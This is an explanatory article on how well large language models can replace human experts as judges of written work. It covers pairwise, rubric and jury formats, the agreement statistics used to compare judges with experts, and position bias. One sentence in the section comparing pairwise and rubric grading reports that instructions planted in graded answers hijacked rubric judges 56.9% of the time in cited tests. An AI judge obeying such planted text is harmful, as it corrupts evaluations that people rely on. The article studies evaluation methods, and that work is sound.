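# How reliable language models are as judges in place of human expert reviewers

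## What a language-model judge does and what expert review does

People who know the subject have usually decided whether written work is good enough, as when a teacher marks an essay or a referee reports on a manuscript. Since 2023, researchers and companies have given a growing share of this work to LLM judges, which are large language models instructed to grade, compare or review work by a person or another model.

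A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numerical settings. Developers fit those settings by training the program to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, then train it further, often on human ratings of its replies, to follow instructions. Using such a model as a judge usually takes no new training. Someone writes a prompt containing the work, the question it answers and the criteria, the model generates a reply, and a few lines of code extract the score. Developers can also fine-tune a model on judging tasks or have several models work together, and *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges, covers those types too. The prompt remains the main tool. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found deliberate prompt design in nearly all of the 134 studies they reviewed.

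### The judging formats

Suppose (the case is invented) that the owner of a cooking website wants to know which of two chatbots answers readers' questions better. Her prompt to the judge might run:

> Compare two answers to the question "How do I store a big pot of soup I've just made?" Judge each answer on whether a home cook who followed it would end up with safe food, and on whether it is clear. Explain your view in two or three sentences, then finish with one letter: A, B, or T for a tie. Answer A: "Ladle it into shallow containers and put them in the fridge straight away." Answer B: "Leave the pot on the counter overnight so that it cools slowly and evenly, then cover it and refrigerate. Slow cooling protects the flavour and spares your fridge the extra work."

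The model might reply that answer B is fuller and gives reasons but is unsafe, because a large pot left out overnight stays warm long enough for bacteria to multiply, whereas answer A is brief and safe. It then gives the letter A as its verdict. The owner's software saves the explanation and records a win for the first chatbot.

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes the full text of the best-known prompt of this kind. The prompt tells the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers, because Zheng and colleagues had found that both could sway the verdict. Pairwise comparison gets expensive as the number of chatbots grows, since ranking six takes 15 pairings per question and ranking twenty takes 190. The verdict is also only relative, so the judge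 can pick a winner even when neither answer is fit to publish, and the reader can't tell this from the verdict.

Rubric scoring deals with that problem by having the judge score one answer at a time against written criteria. The owner might assign six points for cooling the soup quickly, two for explaining how long it keeps and two for clarity. Answer A would then get eight, and the two missing points would reveal a gap that the comparison had hidden. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), which tests language models on magistrate-level legal tasks, the judge receives the question, the official marking rubric and the answer, without the name of the model that wrote it, and returns a mark from 0 to 10 with a short justification. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise comparison mostly serves to collect preferences, while grading and educational feedback need a standalone score.

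Absolute scores are harder to give well than pairwise judgments, for people as well as models. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, reports an experiment in which attorneys' pairwise judgments recovered the intended order of quality almost perfectly, while their rubric scores barely did. A GPT-5.4 grader also tracked the attorneys' orderings better when it compared answers than when it applied the rubric. On US exams, however, a pairwise judge with the rubric in its prompt only matched ordinary rubric grading. Rubric graders are also vulnerable to instructions planted in an answer, because the model reads the answer as part of its prompt. In tests that *SoK* cites, such attacks succeeded 56.9% of the time on average.

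Either format can include a reference answer, which is a correct or model answer written by an expert. For the soup, it might read "shallow containers, into the fridge within two hours, eat within three or four days". The judge can then compare answers with the reference instead of relying on its own knowledge, which is why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends reference answers for factual tasks where that knowledge may be unreliable. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, gives its judge the task, a reference solution and the candidate's solution, and has it score ten dimensions ranging from the correctness of the result to terminology. Some prompts have the judge draft its own solution before reading the answers. That can help, but the draft is not a reference answer in this sense, because it will also contain any mistakes in the judge's knowledge.

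A jury pools the verdicts of several LLM judges. According to *Who can we trust?* (2026), this is usually done to dilute the biases of any single model and make the result more stable. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) built a jury from three smaller models, each from a different developer. Each model scored every answer independently, and the researchers took the majority vote for right-or-wrong verdicts and the average for scores from 1 to 5. In most of the tests, the jury tracked human ratings more closely than a single GPT-4 judge did, and at the prices of the time it cost between a seventh and an eighth as much.

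The formats combine freely. *Magis-Bench* uses a rubric and four judges at once, and a jury can just as well compare pairs.

### Where the practice came from

Before 2023, researchers who scored machine-written text automatically mostly counted the words it shared with a reference text. BLEU and ROUGE, the standard measures in translation and summarisation, work this way. They are little use for judging a travel blog post about Hawaii, because many good posts would share few words with one another.

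In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) gave several models and three certified English teachers the same instructions, questions and stories. People had written 200 of the stories, and GPT-2, an older and much weaker model, had written the other 200. The teachers and the two strongest models rated the human stories higher, while two weaker models showed no clear preference. A teacher cost US$140 for 200 stories, and the best model the researchers paid for cost less than US$5.

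In June 2023, Zheng and colleagues published the study that most later work cites and introduced the name "LLM-as-a-judge". They wrote 80 two-part questions on subjects from mathematics to role-play, collected answers from six chatbots, and had both GPT-4 and 58 people compare the answers in pairs. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters on 85% of comparisons, and the human raters agreed with one another on 81%. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a strong model can approximate human preferences in a scalable and explainable way.

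The claim concerned which chat answer people like better, which is narrower than much of what people later built on it. The "experts" were mostly graduate students, whom Zheng and colleagues counted as experts because they were more skilled than typical crowd workers. Zheng and colleagues also reported that the model judges had several biases and were weak at grading mathematics, and they acknowledged largely neglecting safety. The judges were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the first Claude, which are now several generations old, so the paper's figures are best treated as historical.

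The practice still spread quickly, in large part because of its price. Within weeks LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) had added a score graded by GPT-4 to a public ranking of chatbots. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, trace the spread from there through later benchmarks to hundreds of documented deployments in companies. In research on search engines, where human assessors used to label which documents were relevant, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, noted that some researchers already suggest human judges may no longer be necessary. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined papers on generating long texts and found LLM judges in half of those its annotators read by hand. A fifth of the papers with LLM judges used them to rate some qualities that no human had rated.

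### What an expert reviewer does

Suppose the website's owner sends answer A to a food-safety inspector before publishing it. The inspector finds two faults. The answer doesn't mention how long the soup keeps, and a reader might put a large quantity of near-boiling soup next to the milk. The omission matters little for a family but more for a care home, so she asks who reads the page. She then decides that the answer can be published with one added sentence. If someone falls ill after following it, people will ask her why she approved it.

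Finding faults, weighing them, deciding and answering for the decision are separable activities, and the weighing draws on more than the facts. Li and colleagues describe the reviewer's task for clinical text as judging whether it is complete, suits the clinical context and is safe for its intended use, as well as whether its facts are right. Written rules do not always settle these judgments. *SoK* describes a Thai bar exam on which three examiners read the same answer differently on a point the marking regulation did not cover. Of 26 LLM judges, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's, which was also defensible.

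An LLM judge can do something like the first three activities. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) lists a judge's possible outputs as a result, an explanation of the result and suggestions for improvement, so a judge can list faults as well as give a score. But studies that compare judges with people rarely use all of these outputs. In the 2023 experiment, the human raters picked an answer or called a tie, and the comparison with GPT-4 used those choices. A study of that design measures whether the model reproduces an expert's decision, but not whether it noticed the same faults or weighed them for the same reasons.

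### What a judge might replace

"Replacing human review" can mean three rather different things, and a judge good enough for one of them may be unfit for another.

The least demanding use of a judge is to replace labels that serve only to compute an average. The website's owner wants to know which chatbot is better overall, and nobody will act on the verdict about any one answer. Mistakes can cancel out in an average. Suppose chatbot A gives the better answer 40% of the time and chatbot B 60%, and the judge gets 15% of comparisons wrong, whichever chatbot should win. The judge will credit A with 0.40 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 43% of wins, which shrinks B's margin but leaves B ahead. If the judge instead wrongly gives A 25% of the comparisons that B should win, and wrongly gives B only 5% of those that A should win, it credits A with 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 53% of wins. The wrong chatbot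 then comes out ahead, although the judge's overall error rate has risen only from 15% to 17%.

A judge can also sort work for human attention. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are dangerous, and the judge flags 120 answers, including 45 of the dangerous ones. An expert then reads 120 answers instead of 1,000, and five dangerous ones go out unread. This is a large gain if nobody was reading the answers before. If the expert used to read all of them, the judge saves her time but lets through five dangerous answers she would have read. Each false alarm takes only minutes to check, so it is reasonable to accept many of them to miss fewer dangerous answers. Passing items to an expert because the judge is unsure or the stakes are high is called escalation.

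The most demanding use is sign-off, the final decision that a particular piece of work can be used, made by someone accountable for it. A judge that approves one bad discharge letter can harm a patient, however accurate it is on average.

Chiang and Lee's results show that a model can match experts' overall preferences while agreeing with them much less on individual items. Like the teachers, their best-performing model preferred the human stories overall on all four qualities it rated. Agreement on individual stories was weaker. Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two raters put items in the same order (1 is the same order, 0 no relation), ranged from 0.12 for the grammar of the GPT-2 stories to 0.43 for their relevance to the prompt. This was partly because the teachers also agreed only weakly with one another about grammar. Still, the model was reliable enough to compare the two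 groups of stories but not to grade an individual pupil's story. Chiang and Lee recommended the model for quick checks during development, and human evaluation before a system goes into real use.

### The argument for replacement

People who propose to put an LLM judge in an expert's place seldom spell out their reasoning. In plain words, it comes to this. A judge can replace experts if:

1. it agrees with them about as often as they agree with one another;
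2. its errors are not systematic, so that they do not favour the same kind of work again and again;
3. its agreement holds on the work it will actually judge, and not only on the work someone tested it on;
4. expert review supplies nothing beyond a verdict.

The following sections examine the four premises. The first sets a fair standard, since a model can't be expected to match experts who disagree with each other, though the raw percentages need to be corrected for chance agreement, usually with Cohen's kappa. The judge in the chatbot example, which leaned one way, shows why the second is also needed. Measurement theory, the branch of social science that Chehbouni and colleagues draw on, likewise distinguishes random errors, which make a measurement unreliable, from systematic errors, which make it invalid, meaning that it no longer measures what it is meant to. The third concerns differences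 between settings, such as between chat questions rated by graduate students and a hospital's own discharge letters. The fourth concerns what experts add by being accountable and by noticing things that nobody asked about.

Chehbouni and colleagues drew four assumptions from the research literature: that LLM judges can stand in for human judgment, are capable evaluators, scale, and save money. The last two explain why anyone would want to replace human reviewers with LLM judges, but they give no reason to think the verdicts are right, so they are not among the premises.

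How much each premise matters depends on the use. An average depends almost entirely on the second and third, and the fourth hardly matters because only a verdict is needed. Sign-off needs all four. In practice, developers mostly check the first. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual routine for building a judge: choose the cases and criteria, write and tune the prompt, score everything, and then typically report how well the scores correlate with a reference measure, such as human ratings. That correlation can support the first premise, but only for the cases the developers chose.

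## Agreement with experts and how it is measured

The first premise is that an LLM judge agrees with experts about as often as experts agree with one another. Testing this requires measuring both rates, and both depend on how researchers count agreement. In one 2026 test, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with human raters on 85% of comparisons but scored 0.49 by another standard formula for agreement.

### Four ways to count agreement

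The agreement rate is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is the right measure of how often the judge will contradict the expert, but raters can also agree by luck. Two people who toss coins instead of reading the answers will still agree on about half of them.

Cohen's kappa removes the luck. It takes the agreement that two raters reached beyond chance and divides it by the most they could have reached beyond chance:

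kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each verdict. Suppose two food-safety inspectors read the same 200 pairs of answers from the cooking website and prefer the same answer in 170 of them (85%). If each inspector picks answer A half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. If each picks A 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa falls to 0.17 / 0.32 = 0.53.

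| Each inspector picks A | Both pick A | Both pick B | They differ | Agreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 85 | 85 | 30 | 85% | 0.70 |
| 80% of the time | 145 | 25 | 30 | 85% | 0.53 |
| 95% of the time | 181 | 1 | 18 | 91% | 0.05 |

The drop in kappa reflects a real difference in how often the inspectors agree on B. When they use both verdicts equally, each picks B 100 times and the other agrees on 85 of them. When they favour A 80% of the time, each picks B 40 times and the other agrees on only 25. At 95%, they agree on more pairs overall, but each picks B 10 times and the other agrees on only one. If B means "this answer is dangerous", the inspectors agree on 91% of pairs but on almost none of the answers that either of them calls dangerous.

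Kappa can also make a good judge look useless. RewardBench contains 2,981 pairs of answers, each with one that people chose and one they rejected. Its standard loading code puts the chosen answer first, so the correct verdict is always A. A judge that picks A 95% of the time then has an observed agreement of 0.95 and a chance agreement of 0.95, so its kappa is zero. Norman and colleagues had to shuffle the order to get meaningful figures. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are deliberately unbalanced, and reports the agreement rate with two alternatives to kappa. One of them, PABAK, sets chance agreement at one half regardless of how often raters choose each option, which would give the inspectors in the last row 0.82 instead of 0.05. Anyone who quotes one of these figures should also give the counts.

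Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of raters and can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5, so it suits a panel of experts who score the same essays on a five-point scale. A weighted version of kappa also accounts for the size of disagreements between two raters. With two raters and unordered labels, alpha is close to kappa, and in Norman and colleagues' results for MT-Bench the two never differ by more than 0.02.

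Rank correlation compares orderings, so it suits someone who wants to know which of several systems is best. The usual versions are Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau, which both range from −1 to 1. For example, nine chatbots form 36 pairs, and if the judge puts two of those pairs in the opposite order from the experts, tau is (34 − 2) / 36 = 0.89.

Rank correlation does not measure whether a judge gives the same marks as an expert. A judge that marks every answer one point too low will order the answers perfectly but never give the expert's mark. The LLM judge in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) ordered the models almost as the human raters did (rho of 0.88), but its marks averaged about half a point lower than theirs on a five-point scale. On individual answers, weighted kappa was 0.635. The judge's marks could therefore be used to rank the models, but on average they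 understated how well the human raters thought the models did. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which screened 54 models as judges, likewise treats correlation alone as insufficient.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 models from nine developers with the same pairwise prompt, in 118 runs that produced about 541,000 judgments. They minimized the models' randomness and turned off or reduced the extended reasoning that some models do before answering. This kept the comparison even, but it may understate how well the reasoning models can judge.

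The three benchmarks differ in where the correct verdicts come from. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons of answers to Zheng and colleagues' questions, each labelled with the answer a person preferred. JudgeBench has 350 items from mathematics, coding, creative writing and analysis, each labelled with the answer that is objectively correct. RewardBench has the chosen and rejected answers described above. Each cell below gives the judge's agreement rate, its kappa and its rank by kappa among the 21 judges, in that order.

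| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85%, 0.51 (1st) | 96%, 0.84 (2nd) | 96%, 0.90 (1st) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85%, 0.49 (2nd) | 96%, 0.88 (1st) | 94%, 0.88 (4th) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84%, 0.47 (5th) | 66%, 0.28 (20th) | 89%, 0.77 (17th) |
| GPT-5.4 | 84%, 0.46 (7th) | 81%, 0.61 (9th) | 94%, 0.88 (5th) |
| GPT-4o | 83%, 0.45 (8th) | 67%, 0.31 (18th) | 88%, 0.75 (18th) |
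| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83%, 0.44 (15th) | 83%, 0.65 (7th) | 94%, 0.87 (6th) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 83%, 0.43 (17th) | 87%, 0.72 (5th) | 92%, 0.83 (10th) |

Eleven of the 21 judges moved four or more places in the rankings between benchmarks. Some of that movement is noise, because all the judges' kappas on MT-Bench lie between 0.38 and 0.51, and neighbouring judges differ by well under 0.01 on average. Llama's fall is not noise, because its kappa is 0.02 below Claude Opus 4.6's on MT-Bench but about 0.6 below it on JudgeBench. Llama gave the correct verdict on 66% of JudgeBench items, where chance would give 50%.

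The most likely explanation, given by Norman and colleagues, is that the benchmarks measure different things. Llama was about as good as the leading models at picking the answer people preferred, but much worse at picking the correct one. A judge's agreement with experts therefore applies to the kind of task it was measured on, and high agreement on chat answers is weak evidence that a model can judge legal opinions or proofs.

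### Why 85% became 0.49

On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa is 34 to 41 points lower than its agreement rate. Norman and colleagues call this "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement. They argue that MT-Bench has three verdicts (A, B and tie) in balanced proportions, so chance agreement is about one third, and an agreement rate of 80 to 85% corresponds to a kappa near 0.48.

The arithmetic does not support this. If chance agreement is one third, 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. For kappa to fall to 0.49, chance agreement would have to be about 0.71, which would require both raters to choose one particular verdict in more than 80% of cases. Balanced labels lower chance agreement and so raise kappa, as the inspectors' figures show.

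Ties seem to account for most of the remaining gap. Norman and colleagues exclude from their agreement rate every comparison the human rater called a tie. They don't state whether kappa also excludes them, but the numbers make sense if it doesn't. In Zheng and colleagues' 2023 data, including ties lowered GPT-4's agreement with human raters from 85% to 66%. If chance agreement is one third, 66% gives a kappa of 0.49, almost exactly the 2026 judges' result. If so, about 19 points of the drop from 85 to 49 come from including ties and about 17 from correcting for chance.

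When raters use two verdicts equally often and there are no ties, the gap between agreement rate and kappa should equal the judge's error rate. The gap is close to the error rate on RewardBench, where the average error rate is 9% and the average gap is 10 points, and on JudgeBench, where the figures are 21% and 24 points. On MT-Bench, the benchmark with ties, the average error rate is 17% and the gap is 39 points.

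The 85% figure leaves out ties, so it covers only pairs in which a person preferred one of the two answers. The judge usually preferred the same one. The excluded pairs, in which people saw no clear difference, are some of the hardest for a judge, since it can get them wrong by declaring a winner. Norman and colleagues' advice to report a chance-corrected figure is still good, but readers also need to know how ties were handled.

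Human agreement figures need the same care. Zheng and colleagues' human raters agreed with one another 81% of the time when ties were excluded and 63% when they were counted, with kappas of about 0.62 and 0.45. GPT-4's corresponding kappas were 0.70 and 0.49, so it met the first premise either way. Comparing GPT-4's 66% agreement with ties counted to the humans' 81% without ties would have wrongly suggested that it failed badly.

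### Good rankings from poor verdicts

Mistakes that favour neither chatbot shrink the better one's lead without reversing it, as the cooking-website example showed, but a smaller lead takes more comparisons to detect. If chatbot X gives the better answer in 60% of comparisons, and the judge gets 35% wrong whichever chatbot deserves to win, X wins only 53%. With a lead that small, chance will put the wrong chatbot ahead about a quarter of the time over 100 comparisons, and about 3% of the time over 1,000. More comparisons make the ranking more reliable, but 35% of the individual verdicts are still wrong.

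Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five current LLMs judge 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a kappa of only 0.27 with the users' votes, yet its ranking of the nine chatbots matched the users' ranking with a tau of 0.89. The kappa is low partly because Han and Kim kept only votes for one answer or the other, so every tie the judge called counted as a disagreement. Users clearly preferred one chatbot in 23 pairs, and 25 of Haiku's verdicts were enough to identify their favourite reliably in 22 of them. With the users' own votes, eight of the 23 pairs needed samples of 50 or more.

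GPT-6 Luna, the low-cost OpenAI model in the study, failed at both levels. Its kappa was 0.05 and its tau was 0.17, so it put 15 of the 36 pairs of chatbots in the opposite order from the users. It reached a statistically significant conclusion about 14 of the clearly separated pairs and was right about seven of them. More verdicts would not have helped, because on most pairs it preferred the wrong chatbot or had no clear preference. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell between Haiku and Luna, each with a tau of 0.67, although they are much stronger models than Haiku.

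Before collecting their results, Han and Kim recorded a prediction that the typical judge would have a low kappa and a tau above 0.8. The median tau was 0.67, so the common claim that rankings survive bad verdicts holds for some judges but not others, and you can't tell from the verdicts which kind of judge you have. Their reference was also a single vote by one user, not an expert opinion. As they point out, Haiku's higher agreement means its preferences are closer to those of the site's voters, but doesn't prove that its verdicts are more correct.

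Agreement also depends on how far apart the systems are in quality. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, tested 26 chatbots for replies that encourage unhealthy attachment, such as flattery or pretending to have a body. Replacing the judge with either of two others hardly changed the ranking (rho of at least 0.96). But the chatbots' rates of bad replies ranged from 14% to more than 60%, and most judges could put systems that far apart in order. The judges were also all LLMs, which might share mistakes. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), on search engines, warns that including many systems of very different quality raises rank correlation, while developers usually need to compare a few strong systems or two versions of the same one. Zheng and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% for badly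 mismatched ones.

*From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024), an earlier study of mathematics answers, found that language model judges were more reliable at ranking models than at judging single answers. It advised against relying fully on individual verdicts in fields such as law and health care. Newer models have higher agreement rates on many tasks, but relying on a single verdict still means that no other verdicts can offset a mistake.

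### How often experts agree with one another

Researchers compare a model's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with one another on the same items. A kappa of 0.6 between a model and an expert is impressive if two experts reach 0.5, but poor if they reach 0.9. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), no model agreed with the human raters as well as they agreed with one another. More recent studies often find that models do as well or better.

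The clearest case of LLM judges matching human agreement is *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026), where the question was clear-cut. Judges and human annotators decided whether chatbots had refused or helped when users requested assistance with scientific misconduct. On 1,000 replies, pairs of human annotators reached kappas between 0.85 and 0.89, and the two LLM judges reached 0.86 and 0.87 against the annotators' consensus. A consensus is a slightly easier target than a single person because it averages out individual slips, but the judges' agreement with individual annotators was also about the human level, at 0.80 to 0.92.

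Marking legal exams leaves more room for opinion. In *LEXam* (2025), the marks given by the three legal experts had pairwise correlations of 0.66 to 0.75. A model whose marks correlated as well with theirs would agree with the experts as closely as they agree with one another, but it would still often give a different mark from any one of them.

Judges with equal agreement figures can also make different mistakes. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to label how chatbots react when a user disputes an answer. The model agreed with an expert on 82% of labels (kappa 0.67), while two experts agreed with each other on 78% (kappa 0.58). The same model had come 20th of 21 on JudgeBench, where it was close to guessing.

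One label recorded whether the chatbot had maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its claim. The judge's kappa with the expert was 0.52, and the experts' kappa with each other was 0.54. Alnasser and colleagues take the similar scores as a sign that the distinction is hard for everyone. But when both experts chose the same option, the judge matched them only 45% of the time. If the judge had struggled with the same replies as the experts, it should have done well on these. Merging the four options into two (kept the claim or dropped it) raised the figure to 85%, so the judge mostly had trouble telling degrees of revision apart.

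### When experts disagree about half the time

The best-known measurements of expert disagreement come from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In 2014 its programme chairs sent 170 of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. They split the reviewers at random and the area chairs, who oversee the reviews, by hand so that both committees covered the same fields. Each paper had at least three reviewers in each committee, and its authors replied to each committee separately. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) looks back on that experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports a repeat in 2021, again with about 10% of submissions. In both years, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

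Suppose each committee accepts 50 of 200 papers, and 25 of those papers are the same. Both committees reject 125 papers and they differ on 50, so their agreement rate is 75% and their kappa is 0.33. They agree much more often on weak papers than on strong ones, since each rejects 125 of the 150 papers the other rejects but accepts only 25 of the 50 the other accepts.

Low agreement between human panels gives some support to replacing reviewers with language models. If two panels of qualified people reach a kappa of 0.33, a model with a kappa of 0.33 disagrees with a panel no more than a second panel would. Authors already accept a process in which the choice of committee decides many cases, so it seems unfair to require 0.8 from a model when no committee reaches it.

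When experts often disagree with one another, a judge can match their rate of agreement without judging well. Suppose half of a set of papers deserve acceptance, and each expert judges 65% of the papers correctly, with mistakes that are independent of the other experts' mistakes. Two experts will agree on 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.35 = 54.5% of papers. A perfect judge will agree with an expert on 65%, because the expert is wrong about the rest, and a coin toss will agree on 50%. Only 15 points separate the perfect judge from the coin toss, and in a test on 200 papers, the coin toss would match or beat the second expert almost one time in five. If the experts were right about 95% of papers, the gap would be 45 points, and a coin toss would be easy to tell from an expert. This narrow range of scores probably also helps explain why 21 quite different judges score so similarly on MT-Bench, where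 the human raters often disagreed.

Equal agreement rates also don't show that a model judges papers by the right criteria. A human reviewer might agree with a committee because she spots the same flawed experiment, while a model might agree just as often by favouring fluent papers on fashionable subjects, if committees also favour them.

Matching the level of agreement between experts is therefore stronger evidence for a judge when that level is high. If a judge reaches the human kappa of 0.85 on whether a chatbot refused a request, that is strong evidence that it can do the labelling. Reaching the human kappa of 0.33 on conference papers would be consistent with either excellent or very poor judgment. One remedy is to compare the judge with the pooled verdict of several experts, so that their individual mistakes cancel out. This works when the experts are all aiming at the same answer and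 sometimes miss, but when they want different things from the work, pooling treats a defensible minority view as an error. The Thai examiners, for example, read an answer differently on a point the marking rules left open. Formal tests of whether a judge can replace one expert on a panel make the comparison more precise, but they have the same problem because they also take the experts' verdicts as the standard.

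### Repeatability and validity

Repeatability is how often a judge gives the same verdict when asked again about the same item. Researchers report it with the same statistics as agreement with experts, so the two are easy to confuse. A repeatable judge may not be valid, meaning its verdicts may not measure what they are meant to. A kitchen scale that reads 50 grams heavy, for example, gives the same wrong weight every time.

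A judge needs some repeatability to agree with experts. One that changes its verdict on a fifth of items when rerun cannot consistently agree with an expert on all of them, and a single run may overstate or understate its agreement. Beyond that point, repeatability has little to do with being right. Qwen 3 8B, the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench in Norman and colleagues' study, had the third-lowest kappa on JudgeBench. Very consistent agreement with people can also be hard to interpret. *Judge's Verdict* found four models that agreed with human raters more consistently than people agree with one another, but could not determine whether this came from greater reliability or from oversimplifying complex judgments.

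Models and human experts are hard to compare on repeatability, because few experts grade the same essay twice without remembering it. A model has no such memory between separate runs, so a developer can measure its repeatability in an afternoon without paying any experts. Because repeatability is so easy to measure, there is good reason to be suspicious when it is the only figure reported.

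## Position bias and verdicts that change between runs

The second premise is that a judge's errors are not systematic. The simplest violation is position bias, where the judge favours an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. A judge that always picks the first answer returns the same verdicts on every run, but those verdicts are worthless. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) report in *JudgeSense* that the first version of their test set hid this fault. It put the correct answer first in every pairwise item, so a judge that always answered A looked perfect. They withdrew that version after review and rebuilt the set.

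Random inconsistency also changes verdicts, but in no particular direction. A judge that chooses at random on hard pairs will contradict itself when rerun, but over many pairs it favors neither side.

### Two measures of position bias

The flip rate is the share of pairs whose verdict changes when the two answers swap places. A second measure is how far the first-placed answer's win rate is from one half when the judge sees every pair in both orders. Each answer comes first once, so a judge that ignores position gives first-placed answers half the wins, whatever the answers' quality.

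Suppose the owner of the cooking website tests two judges on 1,000 pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. The first judge decides 800 pairs on merit and picks whichever answer comes first in the 200 it finds close. Those 200 verdicts all change when she swaps the order, so the flip rate is 20%. Across both orders, first-placed answers win 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 60% of the time, a position bias of 0.10. The second judge decides 600 pairs on merit and picks at random in the other 400. About half of those 400 verdicts change, so its flip rate is also about 20%, but its position bias is zero.

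If a researcher always lists chatbot A first and the two chatbots are equally good, A wins about 600 of 1,000 comparisons with the position-biased judge and about 500 with the random one.

Norman and colleagues measured position bias for all 21 judges on MT-Bench, and flip rates and repeatability for 17 of them. They measured repeatability as Krippendorff's alpha between runs of the same judge at the lowest randomness setting.

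| Judge | Repeatability (MT-Bench) | Position bias (MT-Bench) | Flip rate (MT-Bench) | Flip rate (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.889 | 0.013 | 13.7% | 19.6% |
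| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

Position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Neither a model's maker nor its size reliably predicts its bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125 despite being in the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.4-mini was less biased than GPT-5.4. Norman and colleagues had predicted that three models built to reason before answering would all score below 0.05. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, but the test disabled or reduced the models' reasoning.

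Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash combine repeatability above 0.95 with position bias above 0.10. Norman and colleagues call this the "consistency–bias paradox", though it isn't very paradoxical, since a fixed preference for one slot is itself repeatable. Minimax M2.7 and Qwen flip their verdicts on nearly the same share of MT-Bench pairs when the answers are swapped. But Minimax also changes verdicts on reruns with the order unchanged, and its position bias is about a tenth of Qwen's, so many of its flips are probably noise. Qwen's verdicts almost never change on a rerun, so nearly all of its flips must come from the order.

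I'd treat the position bias figures with some caution. If a judge picks the same answer after the order is swapped, the first-placed answer wins one of the two comparisons, so only flipped pairs can move its win rate away from one half. Without ties, position bias therefore can't exceed half the flip rate, yet it does for nine of the 17 judges, including Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ties may explain this. The published definition doesn't mention them, and if a tie counts as a comparison the first answer didn't win, a judge that calls many ties will look biased even if it ignores order. I trust the flip rates more, and on those the two judges still do badly given how repeatable their verdicts are.

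The best current judges flip far less often than those in the systematic studies that made position bias well known. Norman and colleagues put the flip rates in those studies, by Peiyi Wang and colleagues and by Lin Shi and colleagues, at 25% to 50%. Their own 17 judges averaged 10% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, though the comparison is rough because the items differ. Position bias is probably still strongest when the two answers are close in quality, as Shi's study of twelve judges found, according to Bellibatlu and colleagues.

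Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (not the 2024 study of the same title) reached a more optimistic result. It gave five judges pairs of identical answers, for which the right verdict is a tie. None favoured either position by more than 0.04, and Soumik called position bias negligible. But a model can easily recognise two identical texts, so the test is weak evidence of how it handles two different answers of similar quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five judges, is the second most biased in Norman and colleagues' data.

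### Judging in both orders

The standard remedy is to ask twice:

1. Show the judge answer X first and answer Y second, and record which answer it picks.
2. In a separate call, with no memory of the first, show Y first and X second.
3. Translate both verdicts from positions back to answers, so that "the first one" in the second call becomes Y.
4. If both calls name the same answer, keep that verdict. Otherwise record a tie.

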